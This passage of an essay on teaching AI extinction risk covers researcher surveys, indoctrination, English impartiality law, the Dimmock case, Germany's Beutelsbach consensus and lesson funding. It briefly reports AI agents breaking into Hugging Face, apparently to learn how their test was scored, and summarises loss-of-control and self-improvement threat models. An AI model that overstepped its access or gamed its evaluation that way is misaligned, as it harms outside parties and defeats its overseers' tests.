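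Despite the low response rate, a teacher can safely say that many researchers take the danger seriously. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the chance was zero, about 760 published researchers would still have put it at 10% or more. But it isn't safe to teach that most researchers take the danger seriously, because worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Who chooses to answer can change the result a lot. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%.

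The "ten per cent" is also the chance of either extinction or permanent loss of power, not of extinction alone, so it includes researchers who expect people to survive under machine rule. The main version of the question sets no deadline, although AI Impacts gave some respondents in 2023 a version limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents that year gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

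Wording has an even bigger effect on the survey's forecasts of progress. The researchers' estimates gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, the estimates didn't reach 50% until 2098. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers are sensitive to framing, which is why it asks several versions and reports them all.

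Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of the extinction question inflates the danger. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In summer 2024 they instead asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, a response rate of 7.6%. The most common answer was deliberate misuse, at about 11%. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI in line with human values or under human control, and 3% named existential risk. Asked separately about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

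The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher may think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster this century and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. But a teacher who showed pupils only one survey would mislead the class. Both surveys date from 2024, before the Hugging Face breach. Portfolio also notes that AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies.

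Individual researchers have given higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to regulate AI or slow it down. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a group that broadly agrees with the warnings. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that its sample is not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva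 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Experts have also made careful statements that give no probability of extinction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, argues that AI systems may soon do most of the work of developing better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next until years of progress take months. This depends partly on whether the growing supply of AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Past data suggest that it might, but the paper describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the process, and nobody yet has the data to tell whether it would. Chan and colleagues think people could lose control of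 the resulting systems, with extinction as the most extreme outcome, but they call all of these effects uncertain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the support of some 30 governments, is the closest thing to an official summary of the science. It treats loss of control as a serious concern and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

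LeCun argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence needs, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He thinks engineers will be able to build limits into more capable systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly enough for institutions to respond. LeCun's point about domination addresses only some of the warnings, because a system pursuing a badly chosen goal could do harm without any desire to dominate. Investigators concluded, for example, that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

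Researchers also disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Opinion may have shifted since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, in which almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, possibly from the same poll. In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

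### Eight statements put to the tests

In the verdicts below, a question counts as politically live if politicians or organised campaigns are arguing about it. Hess and McAvoy would apply that test only to the statements about policy, but a teacher who goes by what is in the news will apply it to every statement.

| Statement | On the evidence | Do people disagree? | Politically live? | In the classroom |
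|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company in July 2026 | Settled | Hardly | No | State it as a fact and show who investigated |
| Many AI researchers see a real chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster | Settled, as a fact about researchers | Yes, critics dispute the surveys | Hardly | State it as a fact, with the question and the response rate |
| The chance of extinction is above 10% | Open | Yes | Yes | Compare estimates and endorse none |
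| AI is certain to destroy humanity | Settled: the evidence does not support it | Yes | Hardly | Say that nobody has shown this, and explain why |
| AI companies invented the danger to sell their products | Settled: false as it stands | Yes | Yes | Correct the history and leave particular motives open |
| AI could improve itself faster than people can supervise it | Open | Yes | Yes | Explain how it might happen and what might prevent it |
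| Governments or companies should slow AI development | Open | Yes | Yes | Debate it, with pupils arguing both sides |
| A company should not release a system that it expects to kill large numbers of bystanders | Settled | Hardly | No | Endorse it and give the reasons |

The tests conflict most sharply over the claim that companies invented the danger. It is open under the behavioural and political criteria, because many people believe it and politicians have accused AI companies of spreading fear to win favourable rules. But the history shows that it is false. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would design better machines and added that people would have to keep them controllable. A teacher can correct the error without defending the companies by treating whether a particular executive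 exaggerates today as a separate question.

The claim that AI is certain to destroy humanity needs similar treatment. A teacher using the behavioural criterion would present it as one respectable view among several, because some campaigners believe it. On the evidence, she should instead say that nobody can justify that certainty. Even Williams's conditional estimate of 70% leaves a 30% chance that it will not happen. She should also say that nobody can justify the claim that extinction is impossible, since sceptics offer reasons to think it unlikely but no proof that it cannot happen.

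Whether to slow AI down is an open question under all three tests. It would stay open even if experts agreed on every fact, because people differ over how much risk is worth taking. A teacher should therefore correct a pupil who says that the Hugging Face agents killed someone, but not a pupil who concludes that development should speed up.

The principle about killing bystanders is included because some teachers assume that every moral claim is a matter of opinion. A teacher may endorse it under Hand's argument about rules against killing. Pupils might then disagree about the open question of how sure a company must be that a system is safe before releasing it.

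### False balance and false certainty

False balance means presenting two sides as equally well supported when they are not. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about half the articles they studied on climate change in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists mostly agreed that people were responsible. An AI lesson would make this mistake if it staged a debate about whether the July breach took place.

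A debate about extinction can also mislead if it pairs a speaker who is sure of disaster with one who finds the idea ridiculous. In AI Impacts' survey, a quarter of researchers gave answers of at least 10% but below 25%, and many others gave small numbers above zero. Adding a third speaker who thinks disaster unlikely but worth guarding against would represent these researchers better. Alternatively, pupils could mark their own estimates on a line before seeing the researchers' estimates.

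Teachers should give each serious view enough time for pupils to understand its best argument. Fairness does not require equal time, because some arguments take longer to explain. Self-improving AI, for example, is hard to describe in two minutes, while the objection that computing power may run out is easy to grasp.

False certainty usually comes from dropping the conditions attached to a claim. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes a figure of more than 10% "this decade" to Anthropic's safety researchers. The article itself attributes the figure to one man, Evan Hubinger, who gave it for the next ten years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years, but their examples of a catastrophe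 included a financial loss of over $100 billion. A careless worksheet could present both findings as estimates of the risk of extinction.

Teachers may also be tempted to offer false certainty out of kindness. A twelve-year-old who asks whether AI will kill everyone wants to hear no. His teacher can truthfully say that many experts think it very unlikely and that people are working to prevent it. If she says that scientists have ruled it out, he may soon learn that they have not, and trust her less.

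### When an open question closes within a year

In June 2026 it was an open question whether AI agents would attack an outside company without being told to. It had been answered by the end of August. Diana Hess describes issues as "tipping" from open to settled, but her usual examples, such as votes for women, took decades to tip.

When the evidence changes much faster, a teacher can attribute a claim to its source at first and state it plainly once the evidence supports it. On 22 July 2026 she could have said that, according to OpenAI, its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After 26 August, when a full technical report and an analysis by two outside groups were available, she could drop "according to OpenAI". She should not treat related questions as settled too. The breach showed that such an attack can happen, but not how often it will happen or whether a more capable system would be harder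 to stop.

Settled claims can also become doubtful. Jacob Coxon's statement that present models carry no risk of extinction was about the models of September 2026. A worksheet that repeats it in 2029 without the date will apply it to systems Coxon had never seen. Dating every claim about what AI can do takes a few words and prevents most of these errors. When a claim does change, the teacher should tell the pupils she taught it to, if she still teaches them, and explain what changed her mind.

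Examinations are harder to keep up to date, because examiners write them long before pupils sit them. Mill's rule helps, since a question about what an expert believed in September 2026, and why, will still be valid in 2030 even if events have proved him wrong. A good answer may change, however, so a pupil who explains Hinton's reasons correctly and then cites newer evidence against them should not lose marks because the mark scheme is older than the evidence.

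## Partisan teaching and who writes the material

A lesson can be unfair even if it sorts claims about AI into settled and open ones. A teacher can say that whether to slow AI down is an open question, then give one side the best arguments and most of the class time. English law forbids "the promotion of partisan political views" in schools, and German teachers have a professional agreement with a similar aim. Both the law and the agreement followed disputes in which people accused teachers of indoctrinating children. Philosophers disagree about what counts as indoctrination.

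### Four accounts of indoctrination

In *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), Ivan Snook, a New Zealand philosopher of education, argued that a teacher indoctrinates when she intends her pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. On this account, a teacher who tries to convince a class that AI will kill them, whatever evidence they later see, is indoctrinating them even if none of them believe her. But nobody can observe an intention directly, and the definition may not cover a sincere teacher who passes on slogans she has never questioned.

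Other philosophers identify indoctrination by the teacher's method, such as drill, ridicule of objections, or frightening pictures in place of reasons. A classroom observer can see these methods. But a five-year-old learns by repetition not to run into the road, and few people would call that indoctrination.

The British philosopher Antony Flew defined indoctrination by its content, as implanting a firm belief in doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true. Teaching that AI will certainly destroy humanity would count, as would teaching that it certainly won't. But a teacher who punishes every question about evolution does her pupils much the same harm, even though evolution is true.

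Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena define indoctrination by its result, a closed mind, meaning that the pupil keeps a belief by refusing to take contrary reasons seriously. The condition that compulsory content must be fair rests on this account, because it requires that pupils can still weigh reasons against what they have learned. But a closed mind is hard to trace to a school. It may take years to show, and a boy who refuses to consider objections to his view of AI may have learned that from his father or a video channel.

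Partisan teaching, which promotes one side of a political dispute, is a separate fault from indoctrination. A teacher who spends an hour arguing that AI companies should need a licence, then gives full marks to an essay against licensing, has taught in a partisan way without closing anyone's mind. A teacher could also indoctrinate pupils on a matter that no party disputes. Lawmakers have good reason to target partisan teaching, because a head teacher can check a lesson plan more easily than they can judge whether a pupil is willing to think.

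### Peace studies and the 1986 Act

At the 1983 general election, Labour promised to give up all of Britain's nuclear weapons, while the Conservatives called them essential, according to the London School of Economics archive page *How did the UK Government respond to peace activism?* Some schools had begun to teach peace studies, which covered war, disarmament and the settling of conflicts. Supporters of such lessons, in Britain and elsewhere, pointed to surveys that had found the threat of nuclear war was a major source of anxiety for young people, a reason teachers would hear again in 2026. In *The Debate About Peace Education*, Richards traced the lessons partly to these surveys and more directly to public concern about the weapons, but found no clear agreement on what they should contain or how to teach them.

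Conservatives suspected propaganda. In June 1982 Rhodes Boyson, an education minister, objected to any separate subject "concerned simply with advocating unilateral disarmament", in which Britain would disarm without waiting for other countries (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, June 1982). In February 1983 Sir John Biggs-Davison, a Conservative MP, complained of one-sided material in schools and recommended material from government departments, which he considered balanced (Hansard, February 1983). Lord Hatch, a Labour peer, had already taken the opposite view of government material. He accused the Foreign Office of sending schools unsolicited pamphlets "of a pro-nuclear character", one of them titled *The Balanced View* (Hansard, December 1982).

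In 1984 Baroness Cox, a Conservative peer, and the philosopher Roger Scruton published a pamphlet, *Peace Studies: A Critical Survey*. They argued that peace studies was not a genuine discipline and that its teaching took political conclusions for granted. The first argument is weak, since schools teach road safety without asking what discipline it belongs to. The second is more serious, but it needed evidence from classrooms.

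The critics had some evidence. Edward Leigh, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that governors at a Manchester school had voted six to two against a motion to teach both sides of the disarmament question, according to Hansard. Other evidence was weaker. In February 1986, Cox opened a Lords debate on what she called the politicisation of education (Hansard, 1986). Another peer objected that she had used comments by Teachers for Peace, the teachers' branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), to attack the peace studies course at Exeter University. The group did not write the university's curriculum. Cox denied mentioning the university, but other peers contradicted her (Hansard, 1986). Critics of AI lessons could easily make the same mistake by judging a school's course from a campaigner's website.

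Cox's first attempt at a law was a broad amendment, moved in April 1986, that would have made councils forbid any teaching or discussion likely to undermine commitment to parliamentary democracy (Hansard, 1986). Because it judged teaching by its likely effect, a teacher could have broken the rule by honestly explaining why some people reject parliaments. By May she and peers from other parties were proposing to ban political indoctrination and require balance. The Times' *A Vote for Education* (1986) supported them but admitted that nobody knew how much biased teaching there was. Opponents called the ban unnecessary or unenforceable. The newspaper replied that forbidding a danger that does not exist does no harm, and that an imperfect law might still deter people. But a vague ban can do harm even where there is no danger, because it can frighten careful teachers away from a subject they would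 have taught well.

The government resisted, with Labour's support, and offered a milder amendment of its own. It arrived so late that one peer complained of learning its contents from that morning's *Times* (Hansard's *Education Bill [HL]*). The Lords passed Cox's amendment anyway and the government gave way. In October the Lords considered the final text from the Commons (Hansard, 1986). The Education (No. 2) Act 1986 set a strict rule and a softer one. Section 44 told councils, governors and head teachers to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in any subject. Section 45 told them to take reasonably practicable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of political issues. Neither section named nuclear weapons, so the law remained relevant after that dispute ended. In 2022 the Conservative MP Julian Lewis asked ministers to apply it to identity politics (Lewis, 2022, *Education*).

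### *An Inconvenient Truth* in the High Court

Both rules are now in the Education Act 1996, as sections 406 and 407. Their best-known test came in 2007, after the government announced that it would send every secondary school in England *An Inconvenient Truth*, former US vice-president Al Gore's documentary warning about climate change. The film came in a pack with four short films and a link to online notes for teachers. Alan Johnson, the education secretary, called children "the key to changing society's long term attitude to the environment". Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state school, asked the High Court to declare the distribution unlawful.

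The government accepted that the film was political, since it called for expensive measures that would affect taxes, energy and foreign policy. Dimmock's barrister, Paul Downes, argued that a school that shows a partisan film promotes its views, whatever notes come with it, and that balance requires equal time for the other side. The judge, Burton (2007), rejected both arguments in *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*. He held that the Act forbids promoting partisan views but not presenting them, since otherwise a history teacher could not show Nazi propaganda. He also held that "balanced" means "nothing more than fair and dispassionate", so schools do not have to give equal time to, for example, the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He accepted that a scientific hypothesis does not become a political view because some political groups doubt it.

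Burton took "partisan" to mean one-sided and found Downes's list of warning signs useful. A film or lesson may be partisan if it treats disputed premises as obvious, misuses data, or makes claims that pupils cannot test. Other warning signs are glorifying one side while demonising the other, and telling viewers that only one action is right because of consequences that are merely assumed.

The judge found that most of the world's climate scientists supported the film's main claims about climate change. Downes submitted a long list of alleged errors, and the judge concentrated on nine. He put the word "errors" in quotation marks because he was not ruling on the science. He compared the film with the report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research, and with the evidence of the government's expert.

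| What the film claimed or implied | What the court accepted |
|---|---|
| Melting ice will soon raise the sea by up to 7 metres | A rise of that size would take millennia |
| People from Pacific nations have had to evacuate to New Zealand | No evidence of any such evacuation |
| The ocean current that warms western Europe may shut down | Very unlikely, though it may slow |
| Graphs of carbon dioxide and temperature over 650,000 years fit exactly | The two are connected, but the graphs do not show what Gore claimed |
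| Global warming is removing the snow from Kilimanjaro | Nobody can establish that human activity is the main cause |
| Global warming dried up Lake Chad | Evidence insufficient; population growth, over-grazing and regional climate are more likely causes |
| Global warming caused Hurricane Katrina | Evidence insufficient |
| Polar bears are drowning as they swim in search of ice | The only study found showed four bears drowned because of a storm |
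| Global warming and other factors are bleaching coral reefs worldwide | More warming would increase bleaching, but its effect is hard to separate from over-fishing and pollution |

The notes on the website did not deal adequately with any of these. They also suggested that citizenship classes ask what pressures people could put on politicians to respond, and every organisation they recommended for guest speakers agreed with Gore. Burton found that sending out the film with those notes would have breached both sections if the case had not led the government to change the notes.

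The government rewrote the notes during the hearing and agreed to put a printed copy in every pack, because the judge thought a web address was not enough. The new introduction told teachers that the film promotes one-sided political views and that they must not promote those views themselves. The notes corrected each error without minimising the danger. On sea level, for example, they explained that a seven-metre rise would take millennia, but also that the IPCC expected floods to affect many millions more people every year by the 2080s. The government also removed the question about putting pressure on politicians and balanced the list of speakers. The judge therefore made no order except on costs.

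Head of Legal, a law blog, called the judgment "an unfortunate exercise in micromanagement". Courts are an awkward place to edit teaching notes, but Burton pointed out that if it took a court hearing to find the flaws, teachers could hardly have found them without help. Most citizenship teachers would have had to take the science on trust.

### The 2022 guidance on impartiality

In February 2022 the Department for Education published *Political impartiality in schools*, which explains the legal duties without adding to them. The duties also bind academies and independent schools. The department follows Burton in reading "partisan" as one-sided. Burton saw no need to define "political", because the government had conceded the point, but the department credits the court with suggesting that political views are those with a political purpose, such as changing the law.

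Under the advice, an issue can be political when campaigners want a company to change its own practices, so a call for OpenAI to pause training is political even if no bill is before Parliament. Agreement between the main parties does not settle an issue that the public is still debating. Teachers should, where practical, present at least two significantly different views. A lesson that only compared halting AI development with slowing it down would fall short, because both would restrain it. The department uses climate change as an example of separating facts from policy. Teaching the science is not political, but teaching about solutions may be. Teachers may state their own opinions, though the department generally advises against it.

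In *Political impartiality guidance*, Whittaker reported warnings that the guidance would confuse schools and put them off some subjects. Neil O'Brien, a Conservative MP, makes the opposite complaint in *Getting politics out of the classroom*. He cites a Coventry school that criticised a piece of legislation on social media, and asks why nothing happens in such cases. Both complaints could be right, since a rule that courts seldom enforce may worry careful teachers without changing what careless ones do.

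### Germany's Beutelsbach consensus

German civics teachers follow principles that came out of a conference. In 1976 the civic education agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg brought together educators with opposing ideas in the town of Beutelsbach. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, ended the title of his summary with a question mark because the principles were only a proposal, but teachers came to accept them generally. Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, sets out the principles:

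1. Teachers may not overwhelm pupils, meaning catch them off guard by any means in order to give them desirable opinions, and so hinder their independent judgement.
2. Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics.
3. Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways of influencing it.

The German ban on overwhelming pupils combines the accounts that define indoctrination by its method and by its result. The rule about controversy is broader than English law because it covers disputes among scholars. A German teacher would have to present the chance of human extinction as disputed, whereas in England the Act doesn't cover a purely scientific dispute until someone bases a policy proposal on it.

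The two countries differ most over political action. A German teacher could ask the question about putting pressure on politicians that the English government deleted, as long as pupils chose for themselves what to press for. Critics worried that the principle about interests would teach pupils to pursue only their own interests. Reinhardt reports that this principle has been replaced by a revised version that asks pupils to consider their shared responsibility for society. Under that version, a pupil in a lesson about AI would have to weigh her wish for better chatbots against the risk to people who never use them.

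German teachers must be neutral between political parties but have no general duty to be neutral on social questions, according to *Der Beutelsbacher Konsens als Teil des Professionswissens* (2023). The same article reports that the student teachers who know these rules are mostly taking social studies as a subsidiary subject. That would be a problem for AI lessons, which computing or language teachers often teach.

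Reinhardt also adapts the teacher's role to the class. If pupils already disagree, the teacher only has to moderate. If they all agree, the teacher must introduce other views. If they are bored, the teacher may provoke them with a strong opinion but must explain the tactic afterwards. A teacher giving the same AI lesson to two classes could therefore need to argue more strongly for scepticism in one and for caution in the other.

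### A lesson pack on human extinction

P4C Newsroom uses Tes, a British marketplace for teaching materials, to sell a discussion pack about AI and human extinction. The listing opens with a researcher at a leading AI company who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI could cause human extinction. The seller asks pupils how people should make decisions when the stakes are enormous and the future is uncertain. It recommends the pack for seven subjects, from computing to religious studies, and promises "balanced information" with no political agenda. The promise has no legal weight because the duty to provide balance falls on the school.

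Under the approach in Dimmock, a school would first separate forecasts from policies. A claim about the chance of extinction is not a political view, just as the claim that human activity warms the planet is not. A proposal to halt or slow AI is political, so the school must not promote it. The school may still use a teaching pack that includes one-sided views if the teacher presents them as one side of a debate.

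The next step is to look for errors. The figure in the listing matches Evan Hubinger's, but his estimate covered the next ten years and the listing gives no period. The wording also confuses the chance that AI *could* cause extinction with the chance that it will. Pupils might also mistake one man's judgement for a calculation. These are small faults in an advertisement, but a worksheet that repeated them would need correcting.

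A note for teachers in the style of the 2007 corrections could read:

The 10% figure for the risk of extinction is one researcher's estimate for the next ten years, though pupils might think scientists have calculated it. In a survey sent out in December 2024, AI researchers' median answer was also 10%, but it covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, and only about a tenth of those invited replied. Some experts think the danger is far smaller, but pupils should know that many researchers take it seriously.

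The school would then check who else pupils hear from. Hubinger and Jacob Coxon would not be enough, because both are alarmed, so Yann LeCun's reasons for doubt would provide the balance. If the class went on to discuss policy, pupils would also need the arguments for carrying on at the present pace. The teacher should not ask them to sign a petition or write to their MP in support of one side.

The comparison with climate change has limits. In Dimmock, both sides accepted the IPCC's report as the scientific consensus, so the judge had a standard for spotting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest equivalent, but it reports wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is. A reviewer can use it to correct a claim that experts agree on the likelihood, but not to decide which estimate is right. Scale also matters. Burton thought extra care was needed because a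 ministry was sending the film to every school, and one teacher buying a pack is a smaller matter. If the Department for Education adopted such a pack nationally, the pack would need the fuller notes.

### Companies, campaigners and governments as authors

AI companies already pay for a good deal of teaching material. Experience AI, a free set of lessons for pupils aged 11 to 14, came out in 2023. According to *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind paid for the first lessons and advised on them, while the Raspberry Pi Foundation led the writing. Since 2024, Google's charitable arm has funded 27 partner organisations in 25 countries to spread the course, which has reached an estimated 2 million learners. Google Research also built AI Quests, a classroom game, with Stanford University and a design studio. More than 200,000 people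 completed it in the six months after its launch in September 2025.

These courses can be slanted by their choice of examples even if everything in them is true. The AI Quests that Lee and colleagues describe are about forecasting floods, detecting an eye disease and mapping the brain. Each ends with a video in which the researchers behind the project explain how they use AI responsibly. Experience AI includes lessons on bias, but its role models are people who develop AI at Google DeepMind. Pupils learn something true about AI from these examples, but they also see the company's staff presented as the people who solve problems.

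Companies pay to train teachers too. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a training academy with $23 million from three companies. Microsoft was to give $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million, including $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The union aimed to train 400,000 teachers in five years. That is less than $60 a teacher, so the training will probably be short, and a short course is more likely to teach them to use the tools than to judge the companies that sell them.

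Campaigners also write teaching materials. CND still offers free workshops and materials, reaches thousands of pupils in England each year and says it wants them to come to their own conclusions. In the United States, according to Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education*, a hostile account, supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons used foundation grants to write curriculum guides from 1982. AI safety campaigners could do the same. Teachers can already find clips of worried researchers in Palisade Research's interviews. *Political impartiality in schools* allows English schools to invite a campaign group if pupils also receive a balanced account. The department's example is a women's group that campaigns for quotas on company boards. The group may teach the history of feminism but may not ask pupils to sign its petition during the session.

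Governments have more power over lessons than companies or campaigners. They can fund material that serves their own policies, as the Foreign Office did in 1982. ForcesWatch's *Time to give peace education a chance in schools* quotes a critic's figure of £95 million in new funding since 2012 for bringing a "military ethos" into schools, including £50 million for cadet forces. The critic also says that the Ministry of Defence's strategy for young people aims to build support for the armed forces. A ministry can also write the curriculum itself, as China's and England's do, and future ministers can rewrite it. Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, fears that the new primary citizenship lessons will become "a dumping ground for nonsense", according to LBC's *Pupils will learn about AI, disinformation, and how to 'disagree agreeably'*. A minister who wants AI policy in those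 lessons should be willing to let her opponents write them if they win the next election.

### Compliant users or frightened recruits

Many educators suspect that AI literacy lessons train pupils to accept the products. In *AI Literacy without power analysis is just compliance training*, Belshaw quotes James O'Hagan, who complains that the usual courses "train students to use the tools, not challenge the systems". O'Hagan completed five certification courses from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, in under 15 minutes without opening its platform. He wants pupils to ask who funds the tools and who benefits. Lund and Teel make a similar complaint, drawing on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who attacked teaching that deposits knowledge in passive pupils as if in a bank. They think AI literacy is taught this way, so pupils gain skills but don't examine the industry.

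The charge is partly fair, since a course can be too thin to teach anything, as O'Hagan's experience shows. But skill with AI does not make a pupil obedient. A pupil who has seen a chatbot invent a source is better placed to distrust its maker, and Lund and Teel agree that recognising errors and protecting privacy are worth learning. They also concede that the frameworks they criticise have wider aims. Penn State's covers labour and democracy, and the European Commission and OECD want pupils to be AI's "ethical stewards". Teaching pupils only to resist AI would be as one-sided as teaching them only to use it.

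Lessons on large-scale risk raise the opposite suspicion. If a company's warnings advertise its power, a lesson that repeats them gives the company free publicity. Campaigners gain members and donations from alarm. These motives don't make the warnings false, but they are reasons to be careful about who writes the lessons. It helps that the two groups can check each other, since companies have reason to expose campaigners' exaggerations and campaigners have reason to point out what company courses omit.

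### Disclosure, independent authors and published review

The easiest safeguard would be to state on the first page of each lesson who paid for it, who wrote it and what they stand to gain. Lee and colleagues, for example, name Google as both funder and research partner, and one of their paper's two chairs works there. But knowing who paid for a lesson doesn't by itself enable teachers to correct its errors. *An Inconvenient Truth* was open about its author and his cause, and its errors still reached schools.

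Independent authorship deals with the problem earlier. Experience AI is a partial example, since a charity led the development of the content and the company paid for it. This arrangement protects pupils better if the funder cannot approve or withdraw individual lessons and the charity could survive without the money. Public funding removes the commercial interest, but the government has interests of its own. Independent writers can also be wrong or share their colleagues' assumptions.

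Published review offers the best protection against error, provided the reviewers disagree with one another. An opponent with an expert witness went looking for faults in the 2007 notes and found ones that the notes' own panel of experienced educators had missed. But the judge set aside most of the opponent's long list, so review also needs someone to decide which objections are sound. For a lesson on advanced AI, someone who shares Hubinger's fears and someone who shares LeCun's doubts could each mark what they think is false or missing. An editor would then rule on their comments and publish them with the replies.

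Governments can misuse review. In 2015 Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education published teaching material called *Economy and Society*. The employers' federation complained that it was biased against business, and the interior ministry temporarily stopped its distribution. Reinhardt notes that the Beutelsbach consensus was the main reference point in the dispute. Reviewers should therefore be able to demand a correction or an added view, but a minister should not have the power to withdraw material that discusses the minister's own policy. Reviewers would also have to recheck AI material every year, and sellers of single lesson packs are unlikely to have the money for that. A ministry that made the subject compulsory could reasonably pay for the review and leave the decisions to others.

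## Parents who object

Parents may not want their child to attend a lesson on AI even if it passes every check for balance. Courts have debated for decades when parents may keep a child out of a lesson, mostly in cases about religion and sex. The American parents who protested about AI in schools in 2026 were usually objecting to the software on their children's screens, not to lessons about AI.

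### Tools in class and lessons about AI

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year ban on the use of generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other content) by pupils from preschool to eighth grade. The ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). On the same day Los Angeles officials told a school board committee that they had already blocked such tools on school devices for every pupil. This surprised board members, and parents who had come to demand a ban learned that one was already in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026).

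These parents want fewer technology products in class. A New York petition started by Haimson, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked the city to sign no new contracts for products or curricula that use AI, and to pause tools that pupils use or that mine their data. Many of the campaigners also dislike YouTube, long hours on screens and practice software that adapts to each pupil, according to Education Week's *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* (2026). A lesson on what AI is, taught with paper and a whiteboard, raises none of these objections.

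Both cities still intend to teach pupils about AI. New York City requires all high school pupils to complete two 45-minute AI literacy modules, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, and ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* lists bias, risks and ethics among the topics. Los Angeles is writing an AI curriculum while keeping the tools switched off, according to Hindustan Times' *Another big AI ban hits US schools*. A twelve-year-old in New York who may not use a chatbot in class this year will still have to take lessons about chatbots in high school.

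Florida has gone furthest in giving parents control over AI tools. Its board of education adopted an opt-in rule on 16 September, and districts must have policies in place by 1 July 2027, according to CBS News' *Florida Board of Education passes AI rules for K-12 schools*. Under the text put to the board, the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, a school must tell parents the name of each tool, which subjects will use it and how pupils will interact with it. Children whose parents do not opt in get a comparable tool without AI. The rule covers software that pupils use, so a class could read and discuss the warnings about advanced AI without parental consent. The thirteen-year-olds who ask a chatbot about their town's oldest bridge would need consent, although their teacher could probably avoid this by printing out the chatbot's answer.

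Fear of advanced AI may still add to the pressure to ban AI tools in schools. Jeremy Roschelle of Digital Promise, a non-profit that works on technology in schools, told Klein that the frightening news would increase the momentum for bans. But banning an AI mathematics tutor would not stop a company from losing control of its systems, and a parent who worries about loss of control may want her child to hear more about AI at school.

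### Whose decision it is

Philosophers justify parents' authority in different ways, and the justification affects how easily a parent can refuse a lesson. William Galston argues that parents' own liberty includes raising their children in line with their deepest commitments. On his view, a father who objects to a lesson does not have to prove that it would harm his daughter. But she is a separate person who may not share his commitments, and Galston himself lets the state require a minimum of civic education.

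The philosopher John Locke derived parents' power from their duty to look after children who cannot yet reason for themselves. On this view, parents hold their authority in trust, and a refusal counts only if it serves the child. A mother may well be justified in keeping a nine-year-old who has nightmares out of a discussion of extinction. It would be much harder to justify keeping a sixteen-year-old from hearing that experts disagree, if the mother's reason is that the girl might change her mind.

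Amy Gutmann divides authority over education among parents, citizens and professional teachers, because any one of them could misuse sole control. Her view fits compulsory schooling best. Pupils who have 25 hours of lessons a week for 38 weeks spend about a sixth of their waking year in them, so their parents have most of the remaining time to tell them why they disagree with a teacher. A five-year-old is less able than a teenager to weigh one adult's view against another's, which is a reason to give parents more say while children are young.

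### American law from *Yoder* to *Mahmoud*

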